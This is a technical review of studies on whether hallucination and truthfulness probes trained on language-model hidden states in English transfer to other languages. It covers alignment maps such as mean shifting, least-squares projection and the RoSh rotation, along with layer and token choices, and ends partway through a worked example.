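In an appendix, Datta and colleagues illustrate how a signal can be strong in two languages and still fail to transfer between them. In their example, each answer's hidden state is a single number. In English, wrong answers are normally distributed around −5 and correct ones around 5, both with a variance of 1. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and correct ones around −10. Wrong and correct answers are easy to separate within either language, but the English rule, which treats answers above 0 as correct, would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

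For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², where higher scores are supposed to mean correct answers, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ((mean of correct − mean of wrong) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the English example this is Φ(10/√2), which is almost 1. In Urdu it is Φ(−20/√2), which is almost 0. The English detector would put the Urdu answers in exactly the wrong order, and a user could fix it by reversing the scores.

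Real detectors are far from perfect, so a reversal would not take their scores all the way to 0. The Urdu-trained detector for capitals scored 0.70, so reversing its sign would give 0.30. The English-trained detector instead averaged 0.52. Across both versions of the detector and all models, tasks and target languages, only 10 of the 144 transferred scores are below 0.5. The lowest, 0.41 for Mistral 7B on capitals in Urdu, may be a partial reversal. In most of the other cases, the detector ranks answers weakly or almost at random.

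A score near 0.5 fits better with a signal that lies in another direction. With hidden states of thousands of numbers, correct and wrong Urdu answers can separate along a direction that has nothing to do with the English one. Suppose for simplicity that both groups of answers spread equally in every direction and that the detector is linear. If the angle between the two languages' directions is θ, then

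transferred AUROC = Φ(k·cos θ), where Φ(k) is the in-language AUROC

The average scores for capitals would then correspond to angles of about 62° for German and 85° for Urdu. A full reversal would be 180°. Two random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to 90° apart, so the Urdu angle is about what we would expect if the English direction were irrelevant.

These angles are only illustrations, because the actual detectors are not linear. Adding the same vector to every Urdu state would leave a linear probe's ranking unchanged, but it could switch hidden units in a network on or off and change the ranking. From these scores alone, we can't tell whether Urdu answers separate along a different direction or the network fails because Urdu states lie outside the region it was trained on.

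One classifier can handle both languages in the researchers' example, although they also conclude from it that each language needs its own. On their number line, the groups lie in the order correct Urdu, wrong English, correct English, wrong Urdu. A single cut-off can't separate correct from wrong answers, but a network can learn three, at −7.5, 0 and 7.5, and classify over 99% of the answers correctly. The network doesn't need to be told the language, because each answer's position indicates it. The good results of pooled training are therefore compatible with either a shared signal or one that is completely different in each language.

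### English and Arabic in six models

Alansari and colleagues tested transfer between English and Arabic in both directions. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions that exist in both languages, 193 of them for testing. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 180 sampled answers, some of which were to other Arabic questions. GPT-4o counted replies such as "I don't know" as not hallucinated, so the detectors predict whether the model stated something false, which is slightly different from whether it answered correctly.

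Their detectors measure how hidden states change between layers, which is an unusual way to use them. The team converts the state at every second layer into a probability distribution (positive numbers that add up to 1) and compares each distribution with the next in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two distributions, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to produce the other. The team averages both measures over the answer's tokens. For a model with 32 layers, this reduces thousands of numbers per token to 30 per answer. The detectors combine these with similar measures for attention and some statistics of token probabilities.

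These features therefore describe how a state moves through the layers and contain little information about where it lies. If every Arabic state were a copy of an English one with its numbers reordered in the same way at every layer, the cosine similarities would be identical in both languages, but an ordinary linear probe trained on English could fail completely. The experiment tests whether hallucinations disturb the model's processing in the same way in both languages, but it can't show whether English and Arabic share a truth direction.

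For the transfer tests, the team rescales each language's features separately, using unlabelled answers. It replaces each feature value with its rank among answers in the same language, then maps the ranks onto a standard normal distribution. An answer whose cosine similarity is higher than that of 90% of answers in its language gets the value 1.28, whether it is in Arabic or English.

The table shows AUROC for each model, with the transfer gap in brackets, calculated before rounding.

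| Model | Arabic, in-language | English to Arabic | English, in-language | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 (0.00) | 0.67 | 0.66 (0.01) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 (0.04) | 0.70 | 0.60 (0.10) |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.83 | 0.57 (0.26) |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.16) | 0.72 | 0.66 (0.05) |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.14) | 0.70 | 0.57 (0.13) |
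| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 (0.36) | 0.70 | 0.44 (0.26) |

Alansari and colleagues write that transfer consistently lowered performance, but Phi-4-mini showed essentially no drop in either direction. With 193 test questions, differences of a few hundredths are within sampling error. The in-language detectors also used a simpler rescaling of the features, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of changing the language.

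Aya's English-trained detector lost 0.03 on Arabic, but its Arabic-trained detector lost 0.26 on English. The overlap between the model's internal features for the two languages is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why one detector transferred better. The Arabic-trained detector may have relied on features that matter less in English.

SILMA, a version of Gemma 2 9B optimised for Arabic, is the one clear case of reversal. On Arabic, using only the hidden-state features, the detector trained on Arabic scored 0.76 and the one trained on English scored 0.32. A complete reversal would have given 0.24. Rescaling by rank could not have prevented this, because it keeps answers in the same order on each feature. Some pattern of change between layers apparently accompanies false answers in English and true ones in Arabic.

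SILMA's attention and token-probability features transferred well. An English-trained detector that used only these features scored 0.75 on Arabic, close to the 0.79 of an Arabic-trained detector with the same inputs. Adding hidden-state features lowered the English-trained detector's score to 0.43. Across all six models and both directions, attention features alone scored 0.006 higher on average than all the features together. The uncertainty heads that Shelmanov and colleagues transferred from English also used attention and token probabilities without hidden states.

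Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on HalluScore, a separate set of 827 questions written for Arabic, and tested them on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA. These detectors averaged 0.68 over the six models, compared with 0.63 for detectors trained on English TruthfulQA and 0.75 for those trained on Arabic TruthfulQA. Without SILMA, one of the six models, the HalluScore and English-trained detectors both average 0.66. For the other five models, then, Arabic labels from a different set of questions helped no more on average than English labels from the same set.

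## The view that the signal is present but placed differently in each language

Datta and colleagues found that detectors trained on English missed a signal in Urdu hidden states that detectors trained on Urdu could use. If the Urdu signal differs from the English one only in its direction or centre, a developer might not need Urdu labels. They could instead use unlabelled text to fit an alignment map that moves Urdu states to where the corresponding English states lie, and the English probe would then work on them.

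*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies this situation in transformers trained on two artificial languages whose sentences come from partly shared hidden variables. Linear probes trained to recover those variables decode the same information in both languages, but a probe trained on one language works on the other only if the model represents the variables in the same coordinates. The coordinates became more alike with more training data and more text that switched between the two languages.

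### Shift, rotation and a weaker signal

Adding the same vector c to every state of a language leaves a linear probe's AUROC unchanged but moves all the scores relative to the cut-off:

v·(h + c) + b = (v·h + b) + v·c

The English cut-off is now wrong by v·c. Subtracting c from the target-language states fixes this, as does moving the cut-off.

Now suppose that the target-language states are the English ones turned by a rotation R. Then

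v·(Rh) = (Rᵀv)·h

where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Using the English probe on the rotated states is the same as using a probe with direction Rᵀv on the English states. If that direction has nothing to do with correctness, the AUROC drops to chance, although correct and wrong answers are as far apart as before.

The signal can also be weaker in the target language, with the average hidden states for correct and wrong answers closer together but the same spread within each group. Shifts and rotations preserve the distances between states, so they can't move the groups further apart. Stretching some directions doesn't make the groups easier for a linear probe to separate either. For any matrix A, v·(Ah) = (Aᵀv)·h, so a linear probe on the mapped states gives the same scores as some linear probe on the original states, and can't outperform the best possible linear probe for the target language.

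Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and an English probe uses the first number as its score, labeling an answer correct if the score is above 0.

| Target language | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | (3, 0), (1, 0) | (−1, 0), (−3, 0) | 1 | 100% |
| Shifted by (4, 0) | (7, 0), (5, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 3), (0, 1) | (0, −1), (0, −3) | 0.5 | 50% |
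| Weaker signal | (1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0), (−1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 50% |

Accuracy is 50% in all three altered languages, but for different reasons. Subtracting (4, 0) from the states corrects the shifted language, and rotating the states back by 90° corrects the rotated one. In the last row, the states differ along only one line, and a wrong answer lies above a correct one on that line, so no direction gives an AUROC above 0.75.

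This algebra helps explain why Kyriakou and colleagues' French-trained probe ranked Qwen3's Japanese answers poorly, although a Japanese-trained probe ranked them well. A common shift can't cause a gap in AUROC, so the Japanese-trained probe must have used a direction that the French-trained one largely missed.

### Transfer across layers and languages

Xiao and colleagues tested the third view most directly. Using three datasets, they trained probes in one language and tested them in others, with and without an alignment map.

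| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Languages | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Whether the question has a false premise | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao | 1,200 |
| SeaRefuse | Whether the question is about something that exists | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | About 1,200 in the test set |
| TrueFalseMultiLang | Whether a statement is true | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai | 6,085 |

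FreshQAParallel and TrueFalseMultiLang contain translations of the same items, but each language in SeaRefuse has its own questions. In-language probes reached 93% to 97% accuracy on SeaRefuse. Part of that accuracy could come from recognising GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote most of the unanswerable test questions, while the answerable ones came from existing question sets.

The team trained a separate linear probe for each layer and language on the hidden state of the question's last token, then tested each probe on all the other languages. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B.

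Transfer was poor in the lowest layers, improved towards the middle and worsened again near the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, where the English-trained probe still classified only 79% of Khmer questions correctly, compared with 89% of English ones. This 10-point drop differs from the transfer gap because it also includes any effect of false premises being harder to detect in Khmer.

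Probes trained on each of the other languages did worst on Khmer, but probes trained on Khmer did about as well on other languages as on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features that separate the two kinds of question in low-resource languages also exist in high-resource languages, but not the reverse. A weaker signal in Khmer would produce much the same pattern, because every probe would do worse on Khmer, and a Khmer-trained probe would seem to transfer well because its Khmer score was already low.

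The team used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to see how language and truth are arranged. They fitted it three times to the layer-19 states of the true and false statements, labelling the statements by language, by topic and truth together, and by truth alone. In a plot along these directions, the languages formed parallel groups, and a single nearly flat surface separated true from false statements in every language.

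This result suggests that languages differ mainly in directions unrelated to truth, which is close to the pure shift in the example above. However, the analysis used truth labels from all eight languages at once, so it shows that a common direction exists but not that a probe trained only on English would find it. TrueFalseMultiLang also leaves out Khmer and Lao, two of the least-resourced languages in the study.

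The team tested whether the models could make more use of this signal when answering by hinting that a question might have a false premise. The hint raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success on the Vietnamese false-premise questions from 20% to 44%. But this test included only false-premise questions, so a model that became more likely to reject the premise of any question would also have improved.

### Mean shifting and least-squares projection

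Xiao and colleagues call their two corrections training-free, because neither involves retraining the model or the probe. Mean shifting moves every target-language state by the difference between the two languages' average states:

corrected state = h + (μ_source − μ_target)

Computing the averages doesn't require translated text. For English, Thai and Chinese, the team compared averages from parallel questions with averages from about 7,000 unrelated SeaRefuse questions per language. The table shows the accuracy of transferred probes on FreshQAParallel.

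| Layer | No correction | Averages from parallel questions | Averages from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The large gains from mean shifting are in early layers, which are unlikely choices for a detector. At layers 17 and 18, mean shifting added at most about one percentage point.

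Mean shifting also can't change how a linear probe ranks the questions within a language, so all of these gains must come from correcting the cut-off. At layer 4, the uncorrected probes probably ranked questions in other languages quite well but put nearly all of them on one side of the cut-off. AUROC would have shown a much milder failure there, and no benefit from mean shifting at any layer.

Mean shifting could do harm when the two languages have different shares of correct answers. FreshQAParallel avoids this problem because it has equal numbers of true and false premises. But suppose that 38% of answers are correct in English and 14% in Japanese, as for Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA, and that correct answers score 2 on average and wrong ones −2 in both languages, as in the first row of the example. The overall average is −0.48 in English and −1.44 in Japanese, so mean shifting would add 0.96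 to every Japanese score, although the scores need no correction. The probe would then overestimate how likely answers are to be correct in Japanese, where the model makes more mistakes.

Least-squares projection fits a whole matrix instead of a single vector. Let X hold the source-language states and Y the target-language states for the same training questions, with one row per question. The method chooses the matrix W that minimises the total squared error

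‖X − YW‖²

and multiplies each new target-language state by W before applying the source-language probe. The solution is W = Y⁺X, where Y⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Y. When there are fewer questions than numbers in a state, many matrices can fit the training pairs equally well, and the pseudo-inverse picks the smallest.

The team's plots show that projection nearly closed the gap between transferred and in-language probes. With Qwen2.5-14B, some transferred probes did better than in-language ones. After projection, a Chinese probe reached 88.3% on Thai and 88.6% on Malay, a Malay probe reached 88.2% on Khmer, and a Thai probe reached 86.6% on Lao.

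A linear probe on projected Thai states is equivalent to some linear probe on the original Thai states, so these wins don't show that projection added information. An equally good Thai probe exists, but training on fewer than a thousand Thai questions didn't produce it. The comparison also favours the transferred probes, because the team could pick the best of seven source languages for each target.

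The success of projection says less about shared geometry than it first appears to. The projected probe's score for a target-language state y, written as a row, is

yWv = y(Y⁺Xv)

The product Xv is the list of scores that the source-language probe gives to its training questions. Multiplying it by Y⁺ fits a linear regression that predicts these scores from the target-language states. Projecting Khmer states and applying an English probe is therefore the same as training a new Khmer probe to reproduce the English probe's scores on translated questions. This would work even if English and Khmer states were arranged in unrelated ways, provided both contained the signal.

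The English scores closely follow the labels of the training questions, and a false premise remains false when translated into Khmer. In effect, the map gives the Khmer translations the labels of the English questions. This is useful because nobody has to label Khmer questions by hand, but it also explains why projection performs almost as well as in-language training.

### Khmer probes and training on translations

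Probes trained on Khmer did better on states projected from other languages than on Khmer's own states. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation and suggest that projection onto Khmer removes irrelevant detail from the richer English states.

As evidence, they counted how many principal components (independent directions of variation) were needed to cover 95% of the variance. Projecting English states onto Khmer reduced the count from 116 to 87, and projecting Khmer states onto English reduced it from 103 to 97. They also measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the variance. It fell from 26 to 19 for English projected onto Khmer and rose from 16 to 18 for Khmer projected onto English.

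The team found that projected English states vary in fewer directions but did not test whether this explains the probe's higher accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the signal is stronger in English. A Khmer probe would then classify properly aligned English states more accurately than Khmer ones, even if projection removed no noise.

The team also fine-tuned the model itself to translate questions between two languages, without labels showing which questions were answerable. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Khmer-to-English translation raised average probe accuracy on FreshQAParallel by 2.3 points at the best layer, to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on Khmer-to-Thai or Lao-to-English translation raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points. These layers had transferred poorly before, so they had more room to improve.

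Khmer-to-English training also improved Qwen's results in Chinese, which was not part of the training. On SeaRefuse, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Chinese and changed by less than half a point in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms in the model's main language. They did not test whether the improvement was instead a more ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

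### Rotating hidden states inside the model

A language model's output layer is also a fixed linear classifier of hidden states, used for every language. If Arabic states are rotated relative to English ones, the model may represent whether an Arabic claim is true and still give the wrong verdict. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues tested this in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) with eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

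Half of the claims are true. The paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but its list of templates contains only simple relations, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming". Twin cities, shared borders and official languages make up nearly three quarters of the set. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE, and the team scored each claim by how strongly the model favoured TRUE over FALSE as the next token.

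These scores averaged an AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Most of the difference came from the two smallest models. On Arabic claims, the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.523, barely above chance, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.871.

The team trained each probe on labelled claims in the language it was tested on. The score of 0.871 therefore shows that the signal is present in Arabic, but not that an English-trained probe would find it. The team did not test English-trained probes on other languages, with or without an alignment map.

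The in-language probes help distinguish a weaker signal from one that the model fails to use. They averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, a difference of about 0.026 allowing for rounding. The models' own verdicts scored 0.066 below the probes in English and 0.086 below them in the other languages, which widens the gap by another 0.021. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the gap between English and the other languages comes from a weaker signal, which a rotation cannot fix.

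The team's correction, RoSh, combines a shift with a rotation:

corrected state = (h − μ_target)R + μ_English

It moves the centre of the target-language states to zero, rotates them and moves them to the English centre. To find R, let A and B hold the centred target-language and English states for the same claims, one claim per row. The orthogonal Procrustes method minimises ‖AR − B‖ while requiring R to preserve all lengths and distances. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of AᵀB, which factors this matrix into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a list of non-negative strengths, Σ:

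AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

In the rotated language from the example, A has the rows (0, 3), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −3), and B has (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The only non-zero entry of AᵀB is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, which links the second number in the target language to the first number in English. So R turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the English probe works again. The four pairs don't determine what R should do to the first number, because it is always 0 in the target language.

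The same happens on a larger scale with real models. The team fitted R on 750 claims, but each hidden state has 3,072 to 8,192 numbers, so more than one R fits equally well. The choice matters little in practice, because at most 1.7% of a new state's squared length lay in directions that the fitting claims did not cover. When the team used another equally good R for two models, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.001.

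RoSh applies the correction at up to three layers, only to the token just before the answer, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. The rotation needs no truth labels, but the team used labels for the 750 fitting claims to choose the layers, then tested the result on the other 750.

### Gains and controls

RoSh raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841 on Arabic, and Mistral 7B from 0.646 to 0.896 on Portuguese. Of the 56 combinations of model and language, 51 improved, and the largest loss was 0.005. The six larger models gained only 0.01 to 0.03 on average, because their verdicts were already nearly as good in other languages as in English. Arabic remained difficult for some models, such as DeepSeek 67B, which improved only from 0.642 to 0.658.

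In a separate set of runs, the team changed one part of the method at a time. These are the average AUROCs outside English.

| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| Fitted correction at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
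| Rotation fitted on wrongly paired claims | 0.621 |

The shift alone raised AUROC, which it could not do for a linear probe. Here, the shifted states then pass through nonlinear layers, so the shift can change the final ranking.

The control with wrongly paired claims is the best evidence that pairing each claim with its own translation matters. It used the same states in both languages but paired each claim with a random English one, and the score fell far below the uncorrected 0.820. Least squares can match any set of states to any other, but a rotation can bring translations together only if the distances between claims are already similar in both languages. The rotation's success is therefore stronger evidence of shared geometry than a good least-squares fit would be.

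The gains may not come entirely from restoring an English-like arrangement of hidden states. With RoSh's correction, Mistral 7B scored 0.896 on Portuguese, well above its 0.834 on English. If RoSh only moved Portuguese states to where English ones lie, the two scores should be about equal. The team chose layers for the best AUROC in each target language, and English had no comparable tuning. The models also had to answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE in every language, which may favour English-like states for reasons unrelated to truth.

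Ahmad and colleagues also found a technical fault that looked like failed transfer. They first ran DeepSeek 67B with a tokeniser that discarded all non-Latin text, so every Chinese prompt was empty and the model scored 0.501. With a working tokeniser, it scored 0.855.

### Why an unconstrained map helped in one study and hurt in another

Xiao and colleagues nearly eliminated the transfer gap with an unconstrained linear map, but a similar map in the RoSh experiments did worse than no correction. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the RoSh result to fitting the map on only 750 claims in thousands of dimensions, but Xiao and colleagues had no more data per dimension. They fitted their map on about 480 pairs, which probably means 480 questions and their flipped versions, or 960 translations. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so both teams had far fewer examples than dimensions.

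The exact fitting method doesn't explain the difference either. The RoSh control penalised large weights, which usually makes a map more stable, while Xiao and colleagues used no such penalty. Both maps discard any part of a new state that lies outside the directions covered by the fitting examples. That part is small in the RoSh data, and the researchers say losing it can't account for the harm. They also point out that an unconstrained map rescales the directions it keeps.

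The more likely explanation is how the mapped state is used. An unconstrained map fits a separate regression for each of the thousands of numbers in the English state, and with so few examples, many of these predictions will be poor. An external probe computes only one weighted sum of them, with weights v. If the mapped state equals the true English state plus an error e, the probe's score is wrong only by v·e, so an error at right angles to v doesn't change the score. Inside a model, the later layers use the whole state, so an error in any direction can affect the answer.

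Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a similar trade-off when mapping states between models each trained on only one language. More flexible maps reproduced the other model's states with less error than a rotation did, but they were worse at finding a sentence's translation among other sentences. When the team rotated an English model's state and inserted it into a German model that was completing a factual sentence, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. The models shared no parameters or training text, so there was no reason to expect their states to use the same coordinates. The experiment did not include truth probes.

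However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, used an unconstrained least-squares map inside a model and improved its answers. Their method, INCLINE, fits one map per layer on 500 translated sentence pairs. Instead of replacing the original state, it adds a multiple of the mapped one:

new state = h + α(mapped h)

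The team tuned α between −1 and 1 for each language and task. Keeping the original state limits the damage from a poor map, and α can be close to zero where the map doesn't help.

| Study | Translated pairs | Use of the mapped state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 480 to 960 | Input to an external probe | Accuracy close to in-language probes |
| Ahmad and colleagues (control) | 750 | Replaces the original state at up to three layers | AUROC falls from 0.820 to 0.786 |
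| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Added to the original state at every layer | Accuracy rises from 75.0% to 79.9% |

The last row shows BLOOMZ-7B1-MT's average result over seven languages at choosing the right ending for short stories. INCLINE also improved four other models on this task. But the best α was positive for Spanish and negative for Chinese, so for Chinese the method subtracted the mapped state. The gains are therefore not clear evidence that moving states towards English helps.

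Together, the three studies suggest that an unconstrained map can be good enough for a probe but still unsafe as a full replacement for a model's state. This is an inference, because the studies differ in models, tasks and metrics. A direct test would be to train a probe on the English claims from *Fair Fact-Checking*, apply it to Arabic states after each kind of map, and compare the results with those for the model's own verdicts.

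### Parallel data and the model's own answers

A shift needs only unlabelled text in each language, while rotations and least-squares maps need translated pairs. All three studies used fewer than a thousand pairs per language. Wang and colleagues found that adding pairs did not necessarily improve accuracy on Swahili stories, but the choice of pairs mattered. They normally used pairs from news or web text, both for translation into English and for other tasks. With these pairs, the average score on the Flores translation benchmark was 48.2, compared with 46.1 for the unmodified model. It rose to 50.9 when they instead used 500 professionally translated sentences from Flores. The researchers credit the better translations, but these sentences came from the same collection as the test, so a closer match in style and subject may also have helped.

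Collecting a few hundred pairs should be feasible for most languages. The harder problem is that these experiments used premises, invented names and given statements, whose labels stay correct after translation, unlike labels for a model's own answers.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model named the capital of Irion County correctly in English but not in Hindi. If a map turned the Hindi state at the end of the question into an exact copy of the English one, the English probe would predict a correct answer even though the Hindi answer was wrong. A map fitted on pairs of questions could therefore hide exactly the mistakes that a Hindi detector needs to catch, and a more accurate map would hide more of them.

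Applying the probe at the end of the answer might avoid this, because by then the hidden state also depends on the wrong town the model has named. The alignment map would have to come from sentences with the same meaning in both languages, because the model's own English and Hindi answers may name different towns. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tested an alignment map on answers a model generated freely in each language.

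## Whether layer, token and probe design explain the conflicting results

Datta and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last layer, at the start of the answer, and it transferred badly. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a linear probe on an average of all layers, at the end of the question or the answer, and it transferred fairly well. The table compares their designs with those of two other transfer studies.

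| | Kyriakou and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Alansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Weighted average of all layers | Last | Each layer separately | Changes between every second layer |
| Token | Last query or last answer token | First answer token | Last query token | Average over answer tokens |
| Probe | Linear | Network with 256 hidden units | Linear | Three-layer network |
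| Target-language data | None | None | None, or unlabelled questions for an alignment map | Unlabelled answers, for rescaling |
| Metric | AUROC, ECE and two others | AUROC | Accuracy | AUROC |
| Languages | English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese | English to German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | English and ten others, mostly Asian or European | English and Arabic |
| Labels | GPT-4.1 judges | Match with a reference answer | Fixed by the question or statement | GPT-4o judge |

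The first two studies share no target language, and they disagree mainly on factual questions. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because the results also differ on Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams used. On that model, the average transfer gap for factual questions was 0.19 in Datta and colleagues' tests and 0.09 in Kyriakou and colleagues' tests with MKQA.

### The same detector on exam questions

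Datta and colleagues used the same layer, token position and network for both kinds of question, yet their English-trained detectors transferred much better on exam questions. So neither the last layer nor a nonlinear network is enough to prevent transfer.

Either could still hurt transfer when the questions are factual. The model computes next-token probabilities directly from the last-layer state, so that state has to specify what comes next. For exam questions this is one of the same few letters in every language, but for factual questions it is a name that varies with the language.

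The mix of questions could also explain the conflicting results, regardless of probe design. On Global-MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and on MKQA, a probe may transfer partly by detecting which kinds of question are hard. This cue is missing from Datta and colleagues' factual tasks, because each repeats a single question, such as "What is the capital of X?". Transfer may therefore have been harder for their detectors, whatever layer they used.

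### Middle layers and the last layer

Kyriakou and colleagues put each layer's features on a common scale, because the spread of hidden states grows with depth and late layers could otherwise dominate the average. Their probe is linear, so its score before the sigmoid is a sum of contributions from the layers:

score = α₁(v·h₁) + α₂(v·h₂) + … + α_L(v·h_L) + b

To find out which layers' contributions matter, the team removed those of three neighbouring layers at a time. Removing one would have shown little, because its neighbours contain much the same information. In a weight ablation, the team set the three layers' weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. In a representation ablation, it kept the weights but replaced each of the three contributions with one from another test answer, chosen at random. The replacement has a normal size but contains no information about the answer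 being scored.

Removing middle layers did the most damage. Removing late layers sometimes improved transfer, and the team suggests that the probe had learned details of the source language from them. This is the best evidence that late layers can hurt transfer, but it comes from removing a few layers from an average. The team did not report a probe trained on the last layer alone.

The ablations also give only limited support to the idea that middle layers matter because languages share them. If so, removing them should have lowered AUROC more in other languages than in French, the training language. AUROC fell by a similar amount in both cases, and only calibration worsened more in the other languages.

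Choosing the layers carefully was also unnecessary, since a probe that weighted every layer equally did about as well as one that learned the weights. When the team repeated both ablations on the equal-weight probe, almost the same layers mattered, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 between the two profiles. An equal average still includes the middle layers, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can apparently pick out their signal. We can't infer from this result how a last-layer probe would do.

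Xiao and colleagues tested layers one at a time and found that transfer worsened near the output. However, they measured accuracy, so a misplaced decision threshold could account for part of the decline.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared layers without training a probe. They gave models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and applied the model's output matrix W, which normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible token, to the states of earlier layers:

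confidence at layer ℓ = the probability of the model's final answer under softmax(W·h_ℓ)

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The answer always comes from the last layer, so only the confidence in it varies by layer.

In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In many other languages, expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest in the late-intermediate layers (from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and from layer 26 of 32 in Aya) and rose again towards the output. The team found similar results in all eight model families it studied and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The team suggests that training centred on English adapts the last layer to English output, which makes calibration worse in other languages.

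This may explain why the last layer looked like a safe choice to Datta and colleagues. They followed Snyder and colleagues, whose earlier work on hallucinations in factual question answering found no gain from other layers or tokens. But a layer that works as well as any other within one language can still transfer worse to other languages. Datta and colleagues later varied the number of answer tokens but still used only the last layer.

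There are two reasons not to apply Zhou and colleagues' results directly to probes. First, the best-calibrated layer may not be the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3's ECE in Yoruba was 0.08, its lowest outside English, although it answered only 27% of the four-option questions correctly and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.58. Second, the output matrix is a fixed classifier that was not trained to detect mistakes. Datta and colleagues' in-language detectors did well using only the last layer, so a trained classifier can find a strong signal there. The last layer may have caused their detectors to transfer badly, but this remains an inference.

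### Before, during and after the answer

A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The state at the last query token therefore reflects the whole question and none of the written answer, although it may already indicate what the model is about to write. The state at the last answer token can reflect the full answer. Datta and colleagues describe their activations as linking the last prompt token to the first answer token, so their detector uses at most one token of the written answer, which for "Mertzon" could be just the first few letters.

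Kyriakou and colleagues tested two of these positions while keeping everything else the same. The table shows their results for English-trained probes, averaged over both models and five target languages.

| Questions | Token | In-language AUROC | English-trained AUROC | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA | Last query | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| MKQA | Last answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Global-MMLU | Last query | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
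| Global-MMLU | Last answer | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Probing the answer instead of the question helped the English-trained probes on both sets, but on MKQA it helped the in-language probes more, and the gap between the two more than doubled. This may be because in-language probes partly learn which names tend to be right, since about 64% of the MKQA questions ask for an entity, such as a person or place. In Datta and colleagues' factual tasks, every answer is the name of a place or a language, and the gaps are even larger.

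The alternative explanation, that their detector used hidden states from too early to contain enough information about the answer, accounts for little of the failure, at least at the last layer. Averaging over up to ten answer tokens helped only a little. However, this test does not fully reproduce Kyriakou and colleagues' choice, because they used the state at the last token rather than an average.

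### Linear probes and networks under a shift

Adding the same vector to every hidden state can't change how a linear probe ranks them, but it can change the ranking from a neural network probe. Such networks often use hidden units that output max(0, z), which is zero when the input z is negative and rises linearly when z is positive.

Suppose each state is a single number x. In English, wrong answers lie at −3 and −1 and correct ones at 1 and 3. In the target language, every state is 4 higher. The table compares a linear probe whose score is x with two small networks:

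- two units: max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1)
- three units: the same, minus max(0, x − 3)

| Answers | States | Linear score | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, wrong | −3, −1 | −3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| English, correct | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Target language, wrong | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Target language, correct | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 2, 2 | 0, −2 |

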